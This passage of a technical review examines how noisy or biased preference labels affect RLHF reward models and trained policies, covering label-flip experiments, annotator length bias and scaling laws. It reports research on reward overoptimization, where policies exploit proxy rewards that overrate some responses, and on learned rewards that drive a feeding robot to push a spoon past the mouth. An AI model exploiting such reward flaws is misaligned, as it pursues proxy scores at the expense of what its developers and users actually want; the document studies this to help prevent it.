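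Accuracy on noisy labels is not guaranteed to rank two models correctly when some pairs are more likely to be mislabeled than others. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the ranking is reliable for any two models only if the noise is uniform and symmetric. Suppose half the test pairs are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 45% wrong. Model X gets 95% of the easy pairs and 70% of the hard ones right, while model Y gets 90% and 80%. Y's true accuracy is higher, at 85% against 82.5%, but on the noisy labels X scores 71% and Y 69.5%, because the noise shrinks Y's 10-point lead on the hard pairs to one point.

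### Systematic errors

A shared habit of favouring longer answers works differently from a misclick. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model such a habit as a constant b added to the log-odds whenever only one response has the favoured attribute:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b), if only A has the attribute.

They estimated the length bias b on MultiPref, a public dataset with 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99), though some of those wins were surely deserved. Fitting the bias together with the policy gave estimates of b from 0.69 to 0.81.

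If b = 0.8 and 60% of unbiased people would prefer the shorter response in a pair, the bias lowers that response's log-odds from 0.41 to 0.41 − 0.80 = −0.39, so it wins only 40% of labels. Flipping 30% of labels at random would instead leave it with 54%. The table gives the chance that a majority of n independent labels picks the better response.

| Number of labels | Random flips, 30% | Length bias, b = 0.8 |
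|---|---|---|
| 11 | 61% | 25% |
| 101 | 79% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 99% | under 0.1% |

This bias turns any majority below 69% for the shorter response into a majority for the longer one, and it raises a 60% majority for the longer response to 77%. A test set labelled by the same annotators doesn't expose the bias, because its labels are biased in the same way.

Adding annotators doesn't help if they share the habit. Ferrara and colleagues tested this by ending each response with a first name unrelated to its quality. Sixty simulated annotators favoured women's names, with an average b of about 1. DPO raised the policy's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96.

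The labels alone can't determine the bias either, because raising b for every annotator and lowering the reward for length by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The data show which annotators favour length more than others, but someone has to judge, without relying on the labels alone, how much of the shared preference counts as bias. That judgement matters because longer answers are sometimes better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier attempts to remove the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

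Policy training can amplify a small bias in the labels. In an example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a fifth of labels come from annotators whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points in one direction. On an evenly matched pair, this raises the overall preference for one response from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward difference from 0 to 0.12. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of the favored response over the other by exp(0.12/β). With β = 0.1 that factor is 3.3, so two responses that began equally likely end up at 77:23.

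Measured skews in preference data can be small. In the human data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. These averages cover all pairs, including those of nearly equal length, so the small gap doesn't rule out a strong bias on pairs like those in MultiPref. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that reward models may turn modest regularities in their training labels into stronger preferences.

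However, training doesn't always amplify a bias in the labels, and the strength of the bias doesn't by itself determine how far the policy moves. MultiPref annotators favoured Markdown formatting as strongly as length, with log-odds of 0.98. DPO made the answers of a half-billion-parameter model 96 tokens longer, an increase of a third, but changed the rate of Markdown by less than the variation between training runs.

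### Flips that depend on the pair

Between uniform flips and a fixed bias lies a more general model, in which each pair has its own flip rate. Pan and colleagues argue that preference data call for such a model because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, set it out in two stages. The annotator first forms a true preference according to the Bradley-Terry model. Outside factors then reverse the label with a probability e(x) that depends on the pair x:

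q(x) = [1 − e(x)]p(x) + e(x)[1 − p(x)].

They compute e(x) by logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of features through σ. The features are based on length, perplexity and implicit reward. Length is included because long responses tire annotators. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, is a proxy for how hard the text is to read. The implicit reward is a proxy for how clear the choice is. For each of the three, the regression uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them.

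The 1 − 2e argument now applies to each pair separately. If every pair has a 20% chance of being flipped, the flips don't change the ranking the reward model learns, given enough data. But if a fifth of pairs are always flipped and the rest never are, the overall flip rate is still 20%, and a reward model that learns the labels perfectly ranks that fifth backwards.

The paper's experiments come close to this second case. The researchers computed a flip probability for each pair and reversed the label if that probability exceeded 0.8, adjusting the calculation to reach a chosen overall flip rate e. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and measured the accuracy of its implicit reward on unflipped test pairs. If the model learns the reversals and is otherwise unaffected, its accuracy should fall from a to e + (1 − 2e)a. This is the same formula as for a noisy test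 set, although the test labels here are clean.

| Labels flipped | HH_Golden, measured | HH_Golden, predicted | UltraFeedback, measured | UltraFeedback, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | – | 68.2% | – |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 53.6% |

The prediction is within five points in every case, even though the unflipped UltraFeedback run used a larger training set than the others. HH_Golden is a version of HH-RLHF with a wide quality gap between the two responses. Uniform flips would have left accuracy on HH_Golden close to its starting level, given enough data.

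Xu and colleagues also prove that a loss built on the correct e(x) has the same optimum on data with flipped labels as the ordinary loss has on clean data. But e(x) has to be learned, and their proof that training finds it assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences accurately, which in turn depends on having the correct e(x).

Their features let e(x) represent annotators making more mistakes on long pairs, but not favouring the longer response, because both the average length and the absolute difference stay the same when the two responses are swapped. Representing that bias requires two flip rates per pair, one for each true preference, which the more general model of Qu and colleagues allows. Suppose 60% of people truly prefer the shorter response. Annotators in this group flip their labels 40% of the time, while those who prefer the longer response flip theirs 5% of the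 time. The shorter response then wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 38% of labels, and 26% of all labels are flipped. If both groups had the same 26% flip rate, the shorter response would keep its majority, with 55% of labels.

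## Experiments that flip a known share of the labels

In theory, the better response in every pair still gets most of the labels after random flips, so a developer needs more data but the ranking doesn't change. Researchers test this by reversing a known share of a dataset's labels, training as usual and measuring the damage. Those who evaluate only the reward model tend to report little harm, even when 30% of labels are flipped. Those who also train a policy report more. Part of the difference comes from how the studies express accuracy.

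### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, which contains about 55,000 votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. On each dataset they trained reward models from four base models, ranging from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs after 30% of the labels were flipped, as a share of the peak accuracy for that model and dataset.

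| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Thirteen of the sixteen figures are above 90%, and the researchers call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

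A share of peak accuracy makes a reward model look sturdier than it is, because a model that guesses is still right half the time. If the peak is 70%, guessing already earns 71% of it. A fairer measure is how much of the margin over 50% survives:

margin kept = (sP − 50) / (P − 50),

where P is the peak accuracy in percent and s is the share of it that remains. Assume a peak of 70%, which is a plausible figure for these datasets. The best entry in the table, 95.4%, then means an accuracy of 66.8%, with 84% of the margin intact. The worst, 78.9%, means an accuracy of 55.2% and only 26% of the margin. With an assumed peak of 80%, the two models would keep 88% and 44%.

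A second advantage of the margin is that uniform errors in the test labels shrink every model's distance from 50% by the same factor, so they cancel out of the ratio, though not out of a share of peak accuracy. For example, if flipping training labels lowers a model's true accuracy from 90% to 80%, the model keeps 89% of its peak. On a test set with a quarter of its labels wrong, its measured accuracy would fall from 70% to 65%, which is 93% of the peak.

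In the table, Llama 2 kept 78.9% of its peak on HH-RLHF, while Llama 2 Chat kept 92.7%. The likely explanation is that Llama 2 Chat had already learned from some of these pairs with their original labels, since its earlier training included part of HH-RLHF. Its robustness is therefore weak evidence about models that have not seen the original labels before training on flipped ones.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, report absolute accuracies, so the margin can be calculated without assuming a peak accuracy. They propose a method for filtering noisy pairs, but their baseline is an ordinary reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. They trained it separately on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, a set of 80,000 pairs that its makers had filtered for quality. They tested the model trained on Skywork-Reward on RewardBench, a public collection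 of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training data | Test pairs | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Margin kept at 20% | Margin kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Held-out | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 91% | 55% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% | 76% | 56% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% | 57% | 31% |

The HH-RLHF model with 40% flips has 88% of its original accuracy and little more than half of its margin.

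The most carefully filtered dataset lost the most, which seems to conflict with a suggestion by Shen and colleagues that better datasets tolerate more label noise. This may be because random flips distort clear preferences more than close ones, and a filtered dataset probably contains more clear preferences. However, the Skywork model was evaluated on a different test from the other two, so the results aren't directly comparable.

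### How far more data makes up for flips

If random flips only reduce the amount of useful data, the same flip rate should do less harm when the dataset is larger. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) drew either 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large and varied preference dataset. They flipped 25% of the labels and trained reward models from two generations of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They also propose a new kind of reward model, but the figures here are for the standard Bradley-Terry model they compare it with.

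| Base model | Training pairs | Held-out, no flips | Held-out, 25% flips | RewardBench, no flips | RewardBench, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma | 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

Flipping the labels lowered RewardBench scores by 3.4 and 8.2 points with the smaller dataset, and by about one point with the larger. The extra data helped less on held-out pairs from the same source, where the drop shrank from 2.8 to 2.6 points for Gemma and from 3.3 to 2.1 for Gemma 2.

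These figures also allow a rough check of the theory's estimate of how much extra data is needed to offset flipped labels. By the theory's formula, a developer with a 25% flip rate needs 4 times as many labels when preferences are weak, and about 9 times as many when they run at 90:10. Gemma 2 reached 74.5% accuracy with either 400,000 partly flipped pairs or 40,000 unflipped ones, a factor of about 10. If Gemma's accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the dataset's size, its 69.5% corresponds to about 65,000 unflipped pairs, a factor of 6. Small errors in accuracy would shift both factors considerably, but they are of the same order as the theory predicts.

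The results of Shen and colleagues are consistent with this. Their HH-RLHF models needed only 10 to 25% of the dataset to reach 95% of full accuracy. By the formula, flipping 30% of the labels leaves as much information as 6 to 16% of the pairs would, so a model should reach somewhat less than 95% of full accuracy, and the measured range is 79 to 93%. Much of the robustness in the table therefore reflects surplus data. PKU-SafeRLHF has less surplus data, since its models needed at least half of the dataset to reach 95%.

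RewardBench averages should be interpreted with some caution. Two thirds of Gemma 2's 8.2-point fall came from the reasoning pairs, where accuracy dropped from 75.0% to 53.0%, while accuracy on ordinary chat pairs stayed at 96%. But when Gemma trained on 400,000 pairs, flipping labels raised its reasoning score from 65.3% to 71.9%. Wrong labels are very unlikely to have improved its reasoning, so the score on one subset can apparently move by several points for reasons unrelated to label quality.

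### Less confidence, better calibration

Shen and colleagues explain the robustness by looking at the probabilities behind the rankings. As they flipped more labels, the probabilities that the reward models gave to the preferred responses moved closer to 0.5, in every dataset and at every model size. The theory predicts this shrinkage, which doesn't affect accuracy as long as the ranking stays the same.

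HH-RLHF and LMSYS moved towards 0.5 sooner than the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF had more wrong labels to begin with. The arithmetic allows for that. If a share e₀ of labels is already wrong at random and a researcher reverses a further random share f, the total flip rate e satisfies

1 − 2e = (1 − 2e₀)(1 − 2f).

Flipping 30% of the labels at random (f = 30%) leaves 30% wrong in a dataset that was perfectly labelled and 36% wrong in one that started with 16% wrong. Many near-duplicate responses in HH-RLHF would also pull probabilities towards one half, even if annotators made no mistakes.

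The shrinking probabilities also lowered expected calibration error, which measures how closely a model's probabilities match its results. To compute it, researchers group predictions by their stated probability, compare each group's average probability with how often the predicted response was actually preferred, and average the gaps. For the UltraFeedback reward model, tested on RewardBench, this error fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, presumably because the model trained without flips was overconfident.

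Lower calibration error doesn't justify leaving wrong labels in. Shen and colleagues point out that a trivial predictor that always outputs the average label, here one half, has zero calibration error but can't rank anything. A developer who wants less extreme probabilities can divide all the scores by a constant greater than one after training, without changing the ranking.

### Replacing labels instead of reversing them

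Some noise rates in the literature are not flip rates. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied graded labels, which also record how much better one response is. They used HelpSteer2, which labels pairs on a seven-step scale from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Their reward model learns six thresholds that divide the difference between two scores into seven ranges, one for each step. To add noise, they replaced a share of the labels with one drawn at random from all seven steps, so a replaced label could stay the same or still favor the same response.

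With ordinary two-way labels, a random replacement would reverse the label only half the time, so replacing 50% of labels would flip 25% of them. On the seven-step scale, a random replacement reverses the direction in three cases out of seven, produces a tie in one, and keeps the direction in the other three. The second column of the table converts replacement rates into flip rates, leaving out ties.

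| Labels replaced | Flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reward model still learned when the value in the first column was three quarters. That value can't be a flip rate, because a model trained with more than 50% of its labels wrong would learn the preferences backwards. After conversion to flip rates, the results are much like those from the other studies. At a flip rate of 23%, the model kept 75% of its RewardBench margin, close to the 76% kept by held-out accuracy on UltraFeedback at a flip rate of 20% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

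The last row also indicates the size of the measurement error. RM-Bench tests reward models on subtle differences in content and on resistance to style bias. A model trained on random labels should score 50% on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, but this one scored 53.2% on one and 45.2% on the other. Since these scores are three to five points away from chance, the 3.9-point fall on RewardBench in the second row, which doesn't appear on RM-Bench, is weak evidence of harm.

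In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one step up or down instead. Even when they did this to every label, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, slightly above the clean run. A one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a strong preference into a moderate one, but it never reverses one, so the flip rate is zero. For ranking, annotators' getting the direction right seems to matter far more than their agreeing on what counts as "slightly" better. However, this model was built to learn its own thresholds, and the same noise might do more harm to a model trained with a loss that uses fixed weights for each step.

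### From flip rate to win rate

Gao and colleagues measured how corrupted labels affect the trained policy. For Reddit summaries and for the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 770-million-parameter starting policy, both from Google's T5 family. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the starting policy, paired them at random into four comparisons, and used the gold model to assign the correct labels. After corrupting a share of these labels, they trained the policy with DPO and used the gold model to measure how often the new policy's response beat the starting policy's. They repeated each setting with 5 to 10 random seeds.

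They corrupted labels by three rules. The first reverses each label with a fixed probability. The second divides the difference between the two responses' gold scores by a constant γ and draws the winner from the resulting Bradley-Terry probabilities, so most reversals occur in pairs with similar scores. The third adds a random error to each response's gold score and labels the pair by the altered scores, to imitate labels from an imperfect reward model.

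The researchers tuned γ to get the noise rate they wanted from the second rule. They used γ = 0.9 for 20% noise on the summaries and γ = 1.06 for 30% on the dialogues. Bradley-Terry sampling with γ = 1 therefore gives noise rates of roughly 21% and 29%. Even an annotator who behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and made no mistakes, would have about that share of their labels counted as noise if the gold model's ranking were taken as the truth.

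According to the paper's abstract, ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but the results section shows drops that large only at high noise rates. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lower the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, they lower it by 20 to 30. On this evidence, a developer who reduces the share of wrong labels in a dataset from 25% to 15% should expect to gain less than 10 points.

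Even with 45% of the labels flipped, the trained policy beat the starting policy more than half the time. With 50% flipped, which makes the labels random, it won less than half the time, so training made the policy slightly worse.

The theory's exchange rate plausibly explains why the curve is so flat at first and so steep at the end. The training set for summaries has 93,000 entries, so four comparisons per entry would make about 370,000 labels.

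| Flip rate | Equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 370,000 |
| 20% | 130,000 |
| 30% | 60,000 |
| 40% | 15,000 |
| 45% | 3,700 |
| 50% | 0 |

If 60,000 clean labels are nearly as good as 370,000 for a small policy, flipping 30% of the labels does little harm. Raising the flip rate to 50% removes all the remaining information. If so, the flip rate at which the curve steepens depends on the size of the dataset, and a developer with 10,000 labels would reach the steep part at a much lower rate. None of the experiments described here tested this for policies, but results from the reward models that Duan and colleagues trained on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs suggest the same.

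Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three rules at the same noise rate. This is not surprising, because all three produce random errors. On every pair, the better response remains more likely to win the label, and none of the rules favours long answers, a friendly tone or any other feature. The paper's conclusion that the rate matters and the type does not is too broad, because the experiment doesn't test systematic errors, such as the content-dependent flips of Xu and colleagues, which did much more damage.

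Dropping pairs with close gold scores helped against the second and third kinds of noise, but not against uniform flips.

A smaller set of DPO results from Zhang and colleagues gives a second estimate of the curve. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with reference responses on 300 prompts per task. Ties count as half a win.

| Task | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
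| Harmless dialogue | 71.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 68.5% | 56.0% | 46.5% |

With 300 prompts, the sampling error is about five points either way, so the changes in harmless dialogue may be due to chance, but the loss on summaries is too large for that. Summaries lost 11 points for every 20 percentage points of labels flipped, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues report for moderate noise. Helpful dialogue lost only 7.5 points in all, which suggests that the effect of flipped labels does not follow the same curve on every task.

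### A clean and a noisy reward model under PPO

DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, so neither set of policy results shows how label noise affects a policy trained with a reward model. Zhang and colleagues report a test of this in an appendix. They trained one 3-billion-parameter proxy reward model without added noise and another with 30% of the labels flipped, then optimized a policy against each with PPO. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from the open-source OpenAssistant project as the gold standard for evaluating the policies.

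The gold score kept rising during training with the clean proxy, but with the noisy proxy it rose and then declined in the later stages, the usual sign of overoptimization. The policy trained on the noisy proxy also moved further from its starting point in KL divergence. On helpful dialogue, its win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for the policy trained on the clean proxy.

The two win rates add up to more than 100%, so the policies were not compared with each other. Each was presumably compared with the reference responses that the researchers use elsewhere in the paper. The paper usually reports ties separately, so if the 48.7% counts only wins, the second policy may have won more comparisons than it lost. The results also appear to rest on one training run per proxy.

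Taken at face value, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the win rate by 25.6 points. This is compatible with the DPO results of Gao and colleagues, who saw a loss of less than 10 points for each of the first three 10-point increases in flipped labels, but it is near the upper end of that range (less than 30 points in total). The appendix does not give the accuracy of the noisy proxy. The same team's HH-RLHF reward models were 68.1% accurate without flips, 66.5% with 20% flipped and 60.0% with 40% flipped, so about 63% seems likely for 30%. In that case, accuracy would have fallen by about five points while the win rate fell by about 26.

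### Why the policy can lose more than the accuracy suggests

Some of that difference comes from the accuracy scale, on which random guessing scores 50%. In best-of-n sampling, if true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the reward model's accuracy determines the correlation between its scores and true quality, and the expected gain in quality is proportional to that correlation. An accuracy of 72% corresponds to a correlation of 0.64, and 65% to 0.45. With 16 samples, the expected quality of the top-scoring response would be 1.13 standard deviations above average in the first case and 0.80 in the second. The less accurate model therefore keeps 90% of the peak accuracy but only 71% of the gain, which is close to the 68% it keeps of the peak's margin over 50%.

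This simple model can't explain a gold score that falls as training goes on, because under its assumptions more optimization always helps. For the score to fall, the reward model must give some responses very high scores that they don't deserve, which the policy can exploit. Such responses barely affect held-out accuracy, because they are rare in the test pairs and accuracy doesn't depend on the size of a mistake.

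Afsharrad and colleagues compared the size of two reward models' mistakes on RewardBench. When their ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response higher by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. For their graded model, the average was 0.5 and the maximum about 2.5. The number of mistakes differed far less, with 433 for the ordinary model and 282 for the graded one. The researchers argue that confident errors are especially dangerous in reinforcement learning. However, part of the difference in size may only reflect the scale of the scores, because their training method penalizes large thresholds, which probably compresses all of the graded model's scores, including the correct ones. Measuring errors relative to each model's typical reward difference would make the comparison more convincing.

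In Zhang and colleagues' PPO test, flipped labels led to a higher KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. In theory, they should have lowered it, because they shrink reward differences. The noisy reward model may have memorized individual wrong labels and given erratic scores to unusual responses, and PPO then trained the policy toward those that scored high. Or the training code may have rescaled the rewards to a standard size, as many PPO implementations do, which undoes the shrinkage but enlarges the reward model's errors along with the true differences. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

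In the DPO experiments of Gao and colleagues, raising β, which strengthens the penalty on the policy for drifting from the reference model, generally did not reduce the harm from noisy labels. With some kinds of label noise on the summarization task, it made the policy worse. Nobody repeated that check for the PPO runs.

Label noise may also reduce a reward model's accuracy more on unfamiliar text, such as the responses a policy produces in training. Duan and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. With 40,000 training pairs, flipping labels lowered Gemma 2's accuracy by 3.3 points on held-out pairs and by 8.2 points on RewardBench, whose prompts come from elsewhere. With 400,000 pairs, accuracy fell less on RewardBench than on held-out pairs. If the effect is real, it mainly concerns developers with small datasets.

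### What artificial flips leave out

Except in the experiments with a gold labeller, the labels contained errors even before any were flipped. Shen, Duan, Zhang and their colleagues all started from labels with an unknown share of mistakes and added noise. They measured how much the added noise hurt, but a developer who pays for better annotators wants to know how much it would help to remove existing noise.

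The theory can be cautiously extended to estimate the gain from correcting existing label errors. Suppose 16% of the labels in a dataset are wrong at random, the rate that 73% agreement between annotators implies if every pair has one right answer. Correcting them all would help as much as multiplying the number of labels by 1/0.68², or about 2.2, slightly more than one doubling. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling their summarization data raised reward model accuracy by 1.1 points. Shen and colleagues found average gains of 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset where more data helped most. Perfect labels would therefore add roughly one to five points of accuracy. The Gemma results suggest that flips do somewhat more harm than the simple formula predicts, so the gain could be larger.

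Random flips are also a poor model of annotator error. When 30% of labels are flipped uniformly, the reward model trains on many examples in which a rude or absurd answer beats a good one. Real annotators rarely make that mistake, and their errors mostly fall on close pairs and follow shared habits. Uniform flips therefore exaggerate the harm from careless mistakes and omit the harm from shared habits. A reward model that tolerates 30% random flips could still learn to favor long answers from a much smaller share of labels biased toward length. Flipping labels also can't represent pairs in which both responses are bad, such as those Yeh and colleagues found in HH-RLHF.

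The models in these experiments are small by current standards. The largest reward model trained on corrupted labels had 8 billion parameters, and the policies in the study with the most detailed noise curve had 770 million. Larger models might be less affected by wrong labels because they start with better judgement, or more affected because they memorize the labels more easily. The results by size don't settle which is true. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept a smaller share of its peak performance than the two smaller models on every dataset, but its peak may also have been higher.

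The largest share of the errors occurs even without flipped labels, and these experiments don't explain it. Trained on the original labels, the HH-RLHF reward model of Zhang and colleagues disagreed with 32% of the held-out labels, and flipping 20% of the training labels raised that figure by less than two percentage points. Some of the 32% must come from wrong labels in the test set, some from wrong labels in the training set, and some from model errors that better training labels wouldn't fix, but flipping more labels can't show how much each contributes.

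## Experiments that separate label error from the reward model's own error

Other experiments use only labels that are correct by construction, so label error cannot cause any failures that remain. The labels come from either a gold reward model or a simulation whose true reward is a known formula.

### Overoptimization with every label correct

In the 2022 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the proxies learned only from correct labels. Even so, as the researchers optimized harder against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

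gold score = d(a − b·d), with d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at d = a/2b. At twice that distance, or four times the divergence, the policy is back where it started. The researchers chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000.

No label was wrong, so the decline must come from generalization error. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy's scores would make optimization less effective but would not cause a decline. If their variance were half that of the gold score, the paper's formula implies that two thirds of any gain in proxy score would also be a gain in gold score. The decline therefore suggests that the proxy greatly overrates some responses, as it did with flipped labels.

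Correct labels also helped little when there were few of them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially. The proxies lacked information about what the gold model rewards, and they couldn't get it from more training on the same labels.

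### How far correct labels go

Aouad and colleagues measured how the best attainable gold score grows with the number of comparisons. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each. They paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. They increased the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

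Their law states that the policy's gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, meaning how far the policy may move from its starting point. Whichever is smaller, log M or K, limits the gain. A developer with few comparisons gains nothing from a large budget and risks overoptimization by using it.

The theory behind the law treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold scores with standard deviation s. It proves that

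gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The data part of the bound comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels carry no information about any other response. Even someone who knew the exact gold score of each relevant response could only choose the best one, and the best of N normal draws lies about s√(2 log N) above the average. The budget part is also fairly tight. Best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of 1.8, which gives a limit of 1.9 standard deviations, and a perfect reward model would gain 1.77.

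The logarithm makes extra data much less valuable as the dataset grows. The table is an illustration that assumes data is the limiting factor and the gain is exactly proportional to √log(pM). Nobody has measured p, so the table uses two values for it.

| Comparisons before doubling | Increase in gain, p = 1 | Increase in gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 7.3% |
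| 100,000 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 3.7% |

Under the same assumptions, a developer with 100,000 perfectly labelled comparisons would need 4 to 11 times as many to increase the gain by a tenth.

The experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support this exact formula. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a linear fit to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, a fit to log M explained 99.0%, and a fit to M explained 57%. A statistical test could not distinguish the first two fits. For the larger proxies, √log M fit slightly but significantly better than log M. Doubling 100,000 comparisons would increase the gain by 6% if the gain were proportional to log M, compared with 3% under √log M.

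The theory also leaves out generalization, the main purpose of a reward model. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, but a reward model learns features, such as correct code or a polite tone, that carry over to new text. All 128 test prompts were new, so every gain in the experiment depended on generalization, which the parameter p represents only roughly. The evidence for the law is therefore mostly the fitted curves, which come from one gold model and one set of prompts.

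### What noise changes in the law

In the noisy version of the experiment, where 33.6% of the labels differed from the correct ones, the upper limit on the gain is the same as with correct labels. The theorem's lower limit, the gain that a well-designed dataset is guaranteed to allow, keeps its form except for its constant, which now depends on the amount of noise relative to the spread of gold scores. This difference disappears as the dataset grows without limit.

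This guarantee is too weak to be useful at realistic dataset sizes. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the gold scores, noise would reverse about 27% of labels. The proof's bound on the gain lost to noise then falls below one standard deviation only after more than 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The real loss is surely much smaller, but measuring it requires experiments.

Label noise didn't change the shape of the fitted curves, but it made the fit worse. The share of variation explained by √log M fell from about 99% to 95% for the smallest proxy, and from 99% to 95 or 96% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out and the pattern to become clear. A good fit doesn't show that noise was harmless, because a noisy curve can have the same shape but lie lower.

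Combining the law with the sample-size equivalence from the theory of random flips gives a rough estimate of the difference in height. If randomly flipping 30% of 300,000 labels makes them equivalent to about 48,000 clean ones, √log(pM) falls by 8% for p = 1 and by 12% for p = 0.01. Correcting nearly a third of a large dataset would therefore bring a modest gain.

The estimate applies to the peak of each curve, which researchers can find because they can see the gold score. A developer without a gold model may optimize past the peak. In the PPO test by Zhang and colleagues, the gold score under the noisy proxy rose and then declined, so noise may reduce performance more in practice than the peak heights suggest.

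### High accuracy and failed policies

In simulated robot tasks, the true reward is a formula, so researchers can check a learned reward without relying on a gold reward model. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small reward networks on 52,326 correctly labelled pairs of robot movements and then trained policies on the learned rewards. In the three tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm.

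| Task | Reward model accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the learned reward scored the failed policy above the successful one, so the failure came from the reward rather than the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. In those examples, a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth meant a better movement, so the reward model learned to favour smaller values. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward favoured moving the spoon towards the head and even behind it. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced this error, and the reward model needed examples with the spoon behind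 the head to correct it.

Leaving information out of the reward model's input had a similar effect. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, succeeding 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time.

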